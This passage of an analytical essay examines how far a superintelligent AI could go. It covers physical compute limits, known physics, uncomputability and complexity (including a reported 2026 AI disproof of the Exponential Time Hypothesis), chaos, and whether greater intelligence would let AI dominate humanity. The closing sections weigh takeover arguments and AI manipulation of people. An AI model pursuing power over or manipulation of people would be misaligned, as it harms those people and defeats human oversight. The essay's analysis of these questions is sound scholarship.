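Gravity also limits how much hardware can be put in one place. Dan Roberts, in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that about 10³⁷ AI chips together would collapse into a black hole. At the chip weight he gives, the pile would have about 80 million times the mass of the Sun, and its own weight would crush the chips long before it got that big. Roberts, a physicist who became an AI researcher, doesn't expect anyone to build it. He uses the example to show that a godlike AI could not have the unlimited computation people often imagine. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, similarly finds that even a computer made from all the matter in the universe could perform only a finite number of operations.

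### How much room is left?

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much effective compute could still grow. It leaves out regulation and other human constraints.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| More efficient chips | about 6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | about 5 |
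| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | about 14 |

Software, chips and sunlight on Earth add up to 23 orders of magnitude. With the whole output of the Sun, the total is 32.

The figure for chips comes from Landauer's limit. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it loses at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, a chip could then perform 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Present chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for an improvement of

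3 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹³ = 3 × 10⁶

or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Only about two of them are possible with the present kind of chip, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Forethought cites. The allowance of 10 erasures is a guess. Ordinary circuits erase bits at many points within a single multiplication, and if each FLOP took 1,000 erasures, the room would shrink to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Reversible computing could enlarge it.

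The software figure depends on much more guesswork. Forethought assumes that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP during a lifetime of learning. It guessed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If a FLOP is equally useful in both, the brain learns 100,000 times as efficiently, a difference of five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because engineers could improve on both the brain's algorithms and the material people learn from. The figure of 12 orders of magnitude is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15. The comparison may also exaggerate how efficiently the brain learns, because evolution had already shaped it before birth.

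For energy, Forethought starts from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, so that would be around a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and capturing it would do enormous harm to farms, forests and the climate. Capturing the Sun's whole output would multiply the supply by another billion. If the collectors circled the Sun at Earth's distance, a message from one side to the other would take about 17 minutes.

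Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It also thinks all the limits might be higher. An error of several orders of magnitude in either direction would not be surprising.

### Finite, but far above the human brain

Even a rough estimate rules out endless growth. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will use up 23 orders of magnitude of room for growth in 23 years, and 32 in 32 years. Capturing the Sun's entire output would therefore allow only nine more years of growth at that rate. Faster growth would reach the limit sooner.

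How capable an AI would be at that ceiling is a separate question, because effective compute is an input, not a measure of capability. Multiplying it by 10²³ wouldn't make an AI 10²³ times as intelligent, even if intelligence could be measured that way, and much of the increase might go into running more copies. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force methods of approaching the theoretical maximum of intelligence need very rapid growth in compute to make steady gains. Better methods exist, but nobody can calculate how much a given increase in compute would raise the chance of, for example, curing ageing.

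The physical limits are also far too high to keep AI near the human level. If we spread Forethought's 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years of learning, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It uses about 20 watts, so it performs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. That is only a few times better than present chips and about 600,000 times below Forethought's limit. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by several orders of magnitude, but the brain is probably still well below the limit. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that machines could come much closer to the physical limits than brains do, and that a strong advantage in just one or two respects might be decisive.

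The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, suggests that AI might meet a limit before it reaches those set by physics, because the complexity of intelligence may impose limits of its own. His example is Dunbar's number. Primates with larger brains live in larger groups, and the pattern suggests that a human can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is close to such a limit, but equally little reason to think that the limit is far above us. Although he argued against runaway growth, he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years.

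Dunbar's number is a weak example of a limit on AI because it depends on brain size, which people can't increase. Engineers can give an AI system more chips. AI's recent proofs also show that any such limit is above the human level, at least in mathematics. Walsh's caution still applies at higher levels, because AI could run into some other obstacle long before it reaches the physical limits on compute.

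Roman Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that physical limits exist but may be too distant to matter in practice, so progress could still look like an explosion. This is a good defence of the superhuman claim and is consistent with the dominance claim. It doesn't support the near-unlimited claim, because a high limit on compute doesn't show that any particular feat is possible.

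Yampolskiy also speculated that physical constants might change, perhaps faster than AI improves, so that AI would never catch up with its limits. But atomic clock measurements show that the constant that sets the strength of electromagnetism changes by less than about one part in 10¹⁷ per year, if it changes at all. His other example is the expanding universe, in which someone travelling at the speed of light would never reach an edge. The expansion actually reduces how much of the universe an AI could ever use, because it carries distant galaxies away so fast that light leaving Earth today will never reach them.

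Roberts is about right on how much physical limits matter in practice. He thinks they probably don't matter to someone who sees AI as a new technology, even an incredibly transformative one, but probably do to someone who expects an infinitely powerful god.

### Haven't experts been wrong about what is impossible?

A believer in the transcendence claim can reply that the physics behind these limits may be wrong. Experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and 12 years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people of an earlier century could not have foreseen today's weapons, and that we should expect similar surprises from a superintelligence. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists developments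 from 1925 to 2025, including jet aircraft, radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb.

*What could a superintelligent AI do* applies the argument to physics. Extensive observations supported Newton's theory of gravity, but scientists later found conditions in which it failed, and Einstein developed relativity. If a superintelligence found a similar discrepancy in today's physics, it might be able to do things we now believe are impossible.

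Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* accepts that humans have used their intelligence to gain far more control over the physical world in the past two centuries, but argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's book wildly overestimates how much AI will transform it.

Most of the surprises were new uses of known laws. Nobody in 1700 could have foreseen the Moon landings, but the spacecraft followed paths that Newton's laws already allowed. Radio, radar and mobile phones use the electromagnetic waves that James Clerk Maxwell predicted in the 1860s. Rutherford knew that nuclei contained a great deal of energy, but he wrongly doubted that anyone could release it in useful amounts, which was an engineering question. A superintelligence could produce many surprises of this sort without breaking any law of physics.

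The atomic bomb is a better example for the transcendence claim if we judge it by the science of 1825. A chemist then would have said that elements never change into one another and that the total mass of the ingredients never changes, and a nuclear bomb breaks both rules. Discoveries in fundamental physics have therefore sometimes led to technologies that had seemed impossible.

But new physics can also add limits. Newton's laws allow any speed, and it was Einstein's theory that ruled out going faster than light. New theories also have to agree with the experiments that supported the old ones. Engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges, and the rules of 1825 still work in a test tube. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues on similar grounds that a superintelligence might refine physics but very likely wouldn't overturn the laws already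 known. (The mathematical part of the transcendence claim is a separate matter, since no experiment can overturn a theorem.)

### What physicists know about ordinary matter

Another surprise like nuclear energy would require a gap in what physicists know about the matter that machines can use. Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity, leaves no such gap in everyday conditions.

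Carroll relies on a feature of the Core Theory that Newton's theory of gravity lacked. Nothing in Newton's formula indicated where it would fail. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it comes with an energy Λ below which it should be accurate, even if physicists don't know what happens above it. Unknown processes at high energies can still affect particles at a lower energy E, but the unexpected part of the effect typically shrinks in proportion to E/Λ or a higher power of it. What matters is the energy of each particle, and everyday processes are far below the energies that physicists have tested:

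| Process | Electron volts per particle |
|---|---|
| Motion of a proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 |
| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 18 million |
| Carroll's generous limit for everyday life | 1 billion |
| Energy that accelerators have thoroughly tested | 100 billion |

For a carbon bond, E/Λ is about 1 in 28 billion. Whatever physicists discover at higher energies is therefore very unlikely to change chemistry.

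If an unknown particle can push electrons around, quantum field theory implies that collisions between electrons and their antiparticles can create it. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searched for such particles by measuring how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays. Their result corresponded to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, and they already knew of three. This rules out any unknown particle with less than half the Z boson's mass that interacts with matter at least as strongly as a neutrino. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the about 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, roughly one affects an atom there. Heavier particles may exist, but they must be too rare to matter in everyday life. Experiments also rule out any new force with more than a thousandth of gravity's strength at distances of a millimetre or more.

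These results apply to AI because its chips and robots are made of ordinary matter, as are the people and factories it might try to control. Carroll finds it hard to imagine useful technology based on new particles, because they either take accelerators costing billions of dollars to make and decay almost at once, or interact too weakly for anyone to manipulate. He suggests that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technological use was the pion, a particle discovered in 1947. Even quantum computers use laws that physicists have known for well over half a century.

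Carroll gives good reasons for his conclusion, but not a proof. He assumes that the world is entirely physical, that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, and that widely separated events don't affect each other directly. His argument doesn't rule out a force that depends on how particles are arranged, and so appears in a human brain but not in a melon, though he sees little reason to look for one. He also accepts that physicists don't know what dark matter is or how to describe gravity under the most extreme conditions, such as those in the early universe. And knowing the laws for particles isn't enough to work out how to cure a disease, so a superintelligence would still have a great deal to discover.

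Carroll assumes relativity, so his argument can't also be evidence that nothing travels faster than light, though there is direct evidence for that. By Newton's formula, the protons in CERN's Large Hadron Collider have enough energy to travel at about 120 times the speed of light, but they travel about 3 metres per second slower than light.

Carroll could be wrong about new particles having no use. Some theories predict monopoles, heavy particles with a single magnetic pole, which could make protons decay and turn ordinary matter almost entirely into energy. Nobody has found one. An AI that did might be able to get hundreds of times more energy per kilogram from ordinary matter than we get from uranium, but it still couldn't get more than mc².

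### What would count as evidence of new physics?

An AI would need experimental results to show that the known laws of physics are flawed. It might notice a discrepancy in existing data, but it couldn't find one by simulation alone, because a simulation built on those laws can't reveal where they fail.

Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when a result reaches five sigma, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect that large at most 3 times in 10 million. *Five sigma revisited* (Lyons, 2023) explains why the standard is so strict. Many weaker effects have vanished when physicists collected more data. In 2015, for example, two detectors at CERN both recorded a surplus of events at the same energy, a possible sign of a new particle, but the surplus did not appear in the larger samples of 2016. Physicists also look in so many places that some large fluctuations are bound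 to turn up. Finally, a less plausible theory needs stronger evidence.

A high sigma guards against chance fluctuations, but not against mistakes in the measurement. Lyons warns that if physicists underestimate the errors in their equipment and methods by a factor of two, an unremarkable three-sigma fluctuation can look like six sigma. In 2011 an experiment called OPERA timed neutrinos on their way from CERN to Gran Sasso in Italy and reported, at six sigma, that they had travelled faster than light. According to Science 2.0, the cause was a loose cable that had shifted the timing by about 60 nanoseconds. ZME Science reports that four other experiments failed to confirm the result.

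To change what AI can do, a new effect would also have to occur at energies a practical machine can reach and be strong enough to put to use. Other teams would have to be able to build a working device from the instructions.

To test whether a signal can travel faster than light, a laboratory on Earth could pick ten random digits and check whether a machine on the Moon prints them less than 1.28 seconds later, the time light takes to get there. The chance of a lucky guess would be 1 in 10 billion. Other teams would then have to repeat the test with their own clocks and cables. So far, no person or machine has passed a test of this kind.

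## What would remain impossible to compute or predict?

Some limits on computing come from mathematics rather than physics. Mathematicians have proved that no program can reliably answer certain kinds of question, and that answering others would take more steps than any foreseeable machine could perform. Other limits are widely believed but unproven, and AI disproved one of these in October 2026. Imperfect measurements also limit what can be predicted.

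### What no program can do

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. An engineer could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs forever if H's answer is that the program would stop, and stops if H's answer is that it would run forever. When the engineer gives D its own text, H's answer about D must be wrong, so H can't exist. The proof doesn't depend on how fast H is or who wrote it, so it applies equally to a superintelligence.

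Turing proved that no single program can correctly determine whether every program will stop, but an AI might still be right about nearly all the programs that anyone cares about. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with 300 bits of memory has only 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so if it runs for more than 2³⁰⁰ steps, it must have repeated a state and will never stop. Waiting that long would settle the question, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

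Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute. An AI that designs its own successors therefore can't have a test that determines how every possible design will behave. It could still restrict itself to designs that it can prove will behave as intended.

Mathematical proof has a similar limit, which Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931. Suppose a list of axioms never led to a false conclusion and could prove, for every program that never stops, that it never stops. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running a program while working through all possible proofs one by one. Eventually, either the program would stop or the computer would find a proof that it never stops. Since no computer can solve the halting problem, any list of axioms that never leads to a false conclusion must leave some truths unproved. An AI can add an axiom to settle one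 of them, but the longer list will have gaps too, and the new axiom might be false. Gödel also showed that a consistent list of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Genewein and colleagues note that applying such theorems to every possible machine assumes that a computer can simulate every physical process. Most scientists accept this, but the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he were right, a machine that used this physics might solve Turing's halting problem. But Turing's argument would then apply to these new machines, and none of them could determine which machines of their own kind stop.

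Other problems can be solved, but only slowly. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems they can't solve with less, a result called the time hierarchy theorem. The proof reuses Turing's trick. A program can take the text of any other program, run that program on it for a set number of steps, and then give the opposite answer, so no program that finishes within that many steps can match it on every input.

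The time hierarchy theorem implies that some problems need exponential time, meaning that the number of steps multiplies with each increase in the problem's size. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that, for a version of chess on boards of any size, determining which side can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case. An AI could beat every human on a huge board, but it couldn't play every position perfectly. The theorem also implies that enough extra time will always let computers solve more problems.

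### An ideal agent that no computer can run

Even AIXI, the ideal agent with the top score on Legg and Hutter's measure, runs into the halting problem. It makes each decision in three steps:

1. AIXI considers every world that a program could simulate. It starts by giving each a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that world.
2. It compares the worlds with everything it has observed, and shifts weight to those that predicted the observations best.
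3. It calculates the average reward that each possible plan would bring across all the worlds, according to their weights, and takes the first action of the best plan.

If an experiment is likely to help AIXI later, a plan that includes the experiment already has a higher expected reward, so AIXI doesn't need a separate rule to make it curious.

A simplified case shows how efficiently such an agent learns. Suppose the world contains no randomness and the agent always predicts the outcome backed by most of the weight. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true world starts with a weight of 2^(−K) and never loses it, while the total starts at no more than 1, so the agent can make at most K mistakes. If the shortest description of the world takes 10,000 bits, the agent will make no more than 10,000 mistakes, however long it runs.

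No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that describes a world means ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time without output, and no general method can determine which will never finish. Hutter also defined a computable version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and stops each after *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps for every decision, so raising *l* by one bit doubles the number of steps.

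AIXI wouldn't be godlike even if someone could run it. Genewein and colleagues explain that it gets the highest possible reward on average over all computable worlds, but a specialised program can do better at a particular task. AIXI also considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, so it can't consider any world that contains AIXI itself, though a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this. Like any other agent, it has to learn about its world from what it observes.

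### What a trillion times more compute buys

Many practical searches also double in size with each added item. To find the best selection from *n* items by brute force, for example, a computer must check 2ⁿ combinations. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so a trillion times more compute lets it handle only 40 more items. Even the 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate of the physical limits would add only about 106 items.

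Extra compute helps far more with other problems. If the work grows with the cube of a problem's size, a trillion times more compute makes it possible to solve one 10,000 times larger.

| Work for a problem of size *n* | With a trillion times more compute | With 32 orders of magnitude more |
|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 10,000 times larger | about 46 billion times larger |
| 1.3^*n* | about 105 more elements | about 281 more elements |
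| 2^*n* | about 40 more elements | about 106 more elements |

The middle row shows a better algorithm, for which each added element increases the work by 30 per cent instead of doubling it. The same extra compute then adds more than twice as many elements, but the gain is still small. A quantum computer could search 2^*n* possibilities in about 2^(*n*/2) steps, so a trillion times more steps would add 80 elements instead of 40. Physicists and computer scientists have proved that no quantum method can do better if the search has no structure.

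Real problems usually have structure, and nobody knows how much an algorithm could gain from it. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. The standard example of an NP problem is 3-SAT. It has *n* variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables satisfies every clause.

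It is easy to check whether one true-or-false setting of *n* variables satisfies a 3-SAT formula, but there are 2^*n* possible settings. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would lead to fast algorithms for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most computer scientists think P and NP are different, but no one has proved it.

### AI disproves a supposed limit

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(ε*n) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above zero. If it is true, better algorithms may reduce the growth per variable, but only down to a fixed minimum. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis.

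It is false. OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had disproved it, and GeekWeek reports that both models had done so on the same day, 16 October. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the proof checker Lean verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's result, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

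2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)))

where O allows for a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, but only just. Suppose that the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. For a problem with 2²⁵⁶ variables, a number not far short of the atoms in the observable universe, the exponent would be *n*/2. The best older algorithms already achieve about 0.39*n*.

In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the new algorithm is faster than older ones. Even after his improvements, the threshold is about 2⁴²⁰ clauses in a favourable case and about 2^(8.6 billion) variables in general. He also showed that a broad class of similar algorithms can't beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Impagliazzo told AFP that the new algorithm would have no immediate consequences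 for almost anyone outside his field and was not a security threat, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

In a November 2026 paper, Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. It would rule out solving 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps for any fixed *c* below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict this, and many results that relied on ETH still hold under the older hypothesis, with slightly weaker bounds. Brunner and colleagues still treat P ≠ NP as an assumption, and they propose what to assume next if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also proves false.

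AI moved two other supposed barriers in 2026. In November, OpenAI released a new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints such as budgets and capacities. Sophie Huiberts describes it in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of arithmetic steps it takes does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. This settled a major open problem, but linear programming had been known to be in P since 1979.

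The other barrier was the record for factoring the large numbers behind RSA encryption, which rose from 829 to 896 bits in September, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. AI agents set the new record by adapting existing software to graphics chips, without finding a fundamentally faster method. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring the 2,048-bit numbers in common use would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring the 896-bit one. But nobody has proved that factoring has to be this hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it quickly.

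| Supposed limit | Status |
|---|---|
| No program can determine for every program whether it stops | Proved |
| No reliable list of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic | Proved |
| Some solvable problems need exponential time | Proved |
| No algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time (P ≠ NP) | Open in November 2026 |
| No algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^0.99) steps | Open in November 2026 |
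| No ordinary computer can factor large numbers quickly | Unproved |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(ε*n*) steps for some fixed ε (ETH) | Disproved in October 2026 |

Anyone arguing that an AI could never do something should therefore check whether the limit is a theorem. Believers in godlike AI also can't assume that the open conjectures are all false. Even if P equalled NP, the fastest algorithm might take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, in which case doubling a problem's size would multiply the work by about 10³⁰.

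### Do hard problems keep AI weak?

The writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against a sudden leap to godlike AI. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. Naam also pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still can't simulate many molecules exactly.

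The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could copy itself, producing an equally intelligent successor with few resources. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable AI could acquire more.

Gwern's main objection is that complexity theorists usually study the worst case, which people rarely face. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP), but researchers have found provably shortest routes through as many as 85,900 cities. Programs that solve logical puzzles like 3-SAT can handle some planning problems with more than 100 million clauses. Predicting how proteins fold, another of Naam's examples, is also NP-hard in some mathematical models. But evolution favoured proteins that fold reliably, so natural proteins are not worst cases. The AI system AlphaFold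 2 learned to predict many of their shapes.

An approximate answer is also often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible route. A delivery company would gain very little from finding the shortest one.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with the 3358 of a leading program in 2016. The rating formula gives the program an expected score of

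1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

or 94 per cent. If we ignore draws, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Chess itself hasn't become any easier, but an opponent who plays slightly worse at every move still loses almost every match.

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that robots wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity. They would only need better rules of thumb than ours.

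These replies work well against the argument that complexity keeps AI weak, but they are less convincing where an approximate answer is useless, such as a password with one wrong character. Defenders can also choose hard cases deliberately. If an attacker gained 32 orders of magnitude of compute, adding about 106 bits to a key would restore the old level of protection against a search of every key, with very little extra work for the defender. The attacker may then steal the key or tamper with the computer instead, as Gwern describes intelligence agencies doing.

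For some problems, even a good approximation is hard to find. If the variables in a 3-SAT problem are set by coin tosses, each clause with three different variables has a 7/8 chance of being satisfied. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to satisfy a noticeably larger share of the clauses, even when all of them can be satisfied.

Gwern concludes that complexity classes reveal little about what AI can do, and at most show that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

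### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some predictions fail for lack of information, however much compute is available. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew the exact state of the universe and could calculate its entire future. Heninger and Johnson (2023) challenge this idea with chaos theory in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so predictions based on approximate knowledge of the present soon become useless. They put the limit for detailed weather forecasts at about 10 days, after which the historical average for the place is a better forecast.

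A companion article from AI Impacts gives a simple example. A pinball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres and at least *L* = 5 centimetres from the others. Suppose that the ball's path is off by a small distance *d*. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it at a point where the surface has turned by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. A reflection doubles this angle, so by the next disk the error is at least

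2*L* × *d*/*R* = 5*d*

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the initial error is the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after 12 bounces it is

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm

which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can then tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The laws of motion in this example are simple and completely known, so more thinking doesn't help.

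AI Impacts' limit of 12 bounces for any intelligence is probably too strict. It assumes that the ball's position can't be fixed more precisely than the width of an atom, but for an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would by itself allow an error of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller. Since the error grows fivefold with each bounce, however, that improvement adds only about ten bounces. Better instruments extend predictions of chaotic systems only slightly, much as faster computers only slightly extend searches that grow exponentially.

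Some things about a chaotic system can still be predicted. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it can predict its yearly profit quite well. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. Heninger and Johnson warn that statistical prediction doesn't always work, because in some systems the statistics change unpredictably.

They also think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, which could make people harder to manipulate. A commenter on LessWrong replied that people already manipulate one another without superhuman intelligence. The commenter is right that manipulation doesn't require exact prediction, since a swindler who writes to a million people doesn't need to know which of them will answer.

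### Steering instead of predicting

An agent can often get what it wants from a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Expert pinball players, for example, avoid the chaotic parts of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up ramps where its path is predictable.

Another method is to correct the path repeatedly. If a player could measure the pinball's path to within a tenth of a millimetre before every bounce and correct it, the error would never exceed half a millimetre. Without corrections, it would pass 6 centimetres after four bounces. Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to steer, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA used small engine burns and the Moon's gravity to send a spacecraft called ISEE-3 past a comet, with far less fuel than a direct change of course would have needed.

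But an agent still has to know which way to push. To choose a tiny nudge that would turn a hurricane away from a city three weeks later, an AI would have to forecast three weeks of weather both with and without the nudge, and chaos prevents this. The AI could wait until the day before and rely on a short forecast, but a small push would have too little time to grow. A late push might have to be enormous, because a mature hurricane releases heat at roughly 30 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Steady corrections over the whole three weeks would need sensors and machines across a large part of an ocean.

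Commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* identify two more difficulties with steering a chaotic system. An agent that loses contact with the system soon loses control of it. Other agents may also resist. If they react faster, they can cancel a nudge before it grows, and if they make some decisions at random, nobody can predict what they will do. Steering is also useless for anything an AI can observe but not affect, such as an earthquake deep underground.

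None of this would keep AI near the human level, since a large population of fast copies could outdo humanity without predicting everything.

### Three frames of a falling apple

A very intelligent AI might need much less evidence than people do. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a highly intelligent human civilisation that receives a very slow message from outside its universe. People study every detail, work out a great deal about the senders, and eventually outwit them. Yudkowsky compares them to an AI that thinks much faster than its makers. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame, though it might not yet favour the theory.

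An image with a million pixels and 24 bits per pixel contains 24 million bits, more than enough to hold the equations of physics. People surely overlook most of what they could learn from it about light, materials and weight.

But most of those bits have little to do with gravity. If we know the scale and the time between frames, three positions of the apple give one measurement of its acceleration. They can't show whether the acceleration is constant, because a curve of constant acceleration fits any three positions at different times. Testing that would take a fourth frame. Even a million frames wouldn't help much to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes the motion of a slowly falling object by around one part in a billion. For an apple that falls one metre, that is about a nanometre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

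The claim that a superintelligence would consider relativity is also weaker than it sounds, because AIXI considers every computable theory before it sees any data. The important question is when the evidence would favour relativity over its rivals. A real AI couldn't go through every theory by brute force, so it would need good ideas about where to look. Each extra bit of theory length doubles the work, which means a trillion times more compute would extend the search by only 40 bits.

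Prior knowledge can make a few observations decisive. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. Newton's theory predicted that the Sun's gravity would shift the stars' apparent positions by up to 0.87 arcseconds, while Einstein's predicted a shift of up to 1.75. The photographs favoured Einstein's theory. They could help settle the question because physicists had already narrowed it to a few theories and knew what each predicted.

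A set of *n* yes-or-no observations can distinguish at most 2^*n* theories, so picking one out of a million takes at least 20 observations. It takes more if they repeat some of the same information, as successive video frames of the same apple do. A superintelligence could probably choose the next measurement far better than people can, but until someone made that measurement, it couldn't tell which of the remaining theories was true.

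## Does the smarter side always win?

An AI could think far better than people without breaking any of these limits, but it would still have to turn that advantage into power. The usual evidence that it could comes from our own species. According to Scientific American's *What Makes the Human Brain Special*, human brains are about three times the size of those of other living great apes and broadly similar in design. Yet humans now decide whether chimpanzees survive. If such a modest difference gave one species control of the planet, a further step might give AI comparable power over us. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, summarises the argument by saying that humans ought to be wary of creating more capable successors, just as chimpanzees ought to be wary of humans.

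Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's total. If extra thinking had little value, evolution would have favoured a mutation that let the brain do the same work with 19 per cent, and brains would have shrunk. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better thinking must have been worth the energy. The growth eventually stopped, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Skull sizes don't show why it stopped. Bigger heads may have made birth too dangerous, or more thinking may no longer have helped enough.

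The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that clever animals other than humans generally don't dominate their neighbours. Leopards kill chimpanzees in the forests they share, for example. This suggests that intelligence doesn't always bring power, and that something more specific than being the smarter animal seems to have set humans apart.

### Brains or culture?

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, thinks humans succeeded because of culture. People learn techniques they could never have invented alone, improve them a little and teach them to their children. He told Harvard Magazine (2023) that this has even changed our bodies. Humans have small stomachs and short colons for primates of their size, because cooking does part of the digestion.

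Some of these techniques work better if people don't think for themselves. People remove the cyanide from bitter manioc, a root crop, by long soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts too small to taste can do serious harm over years. A clever cook who skipped a step would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. Individual intelligence is also a poor substitute for local knowledge. Robert Burke's expedition set out across Australia in 1860, and he died the next year in country where Aboriginal people had long made a living. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the desert saved the expedition.

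Tests of children and apes fit this account. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes experiments in which Herrmann and colleagues found that two-and-a-half-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems involving physical objects and far better on social tasks. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and children's reasoning has much further to develop, so the result doesn't show that adult humans owe their advantage to social learning alone.

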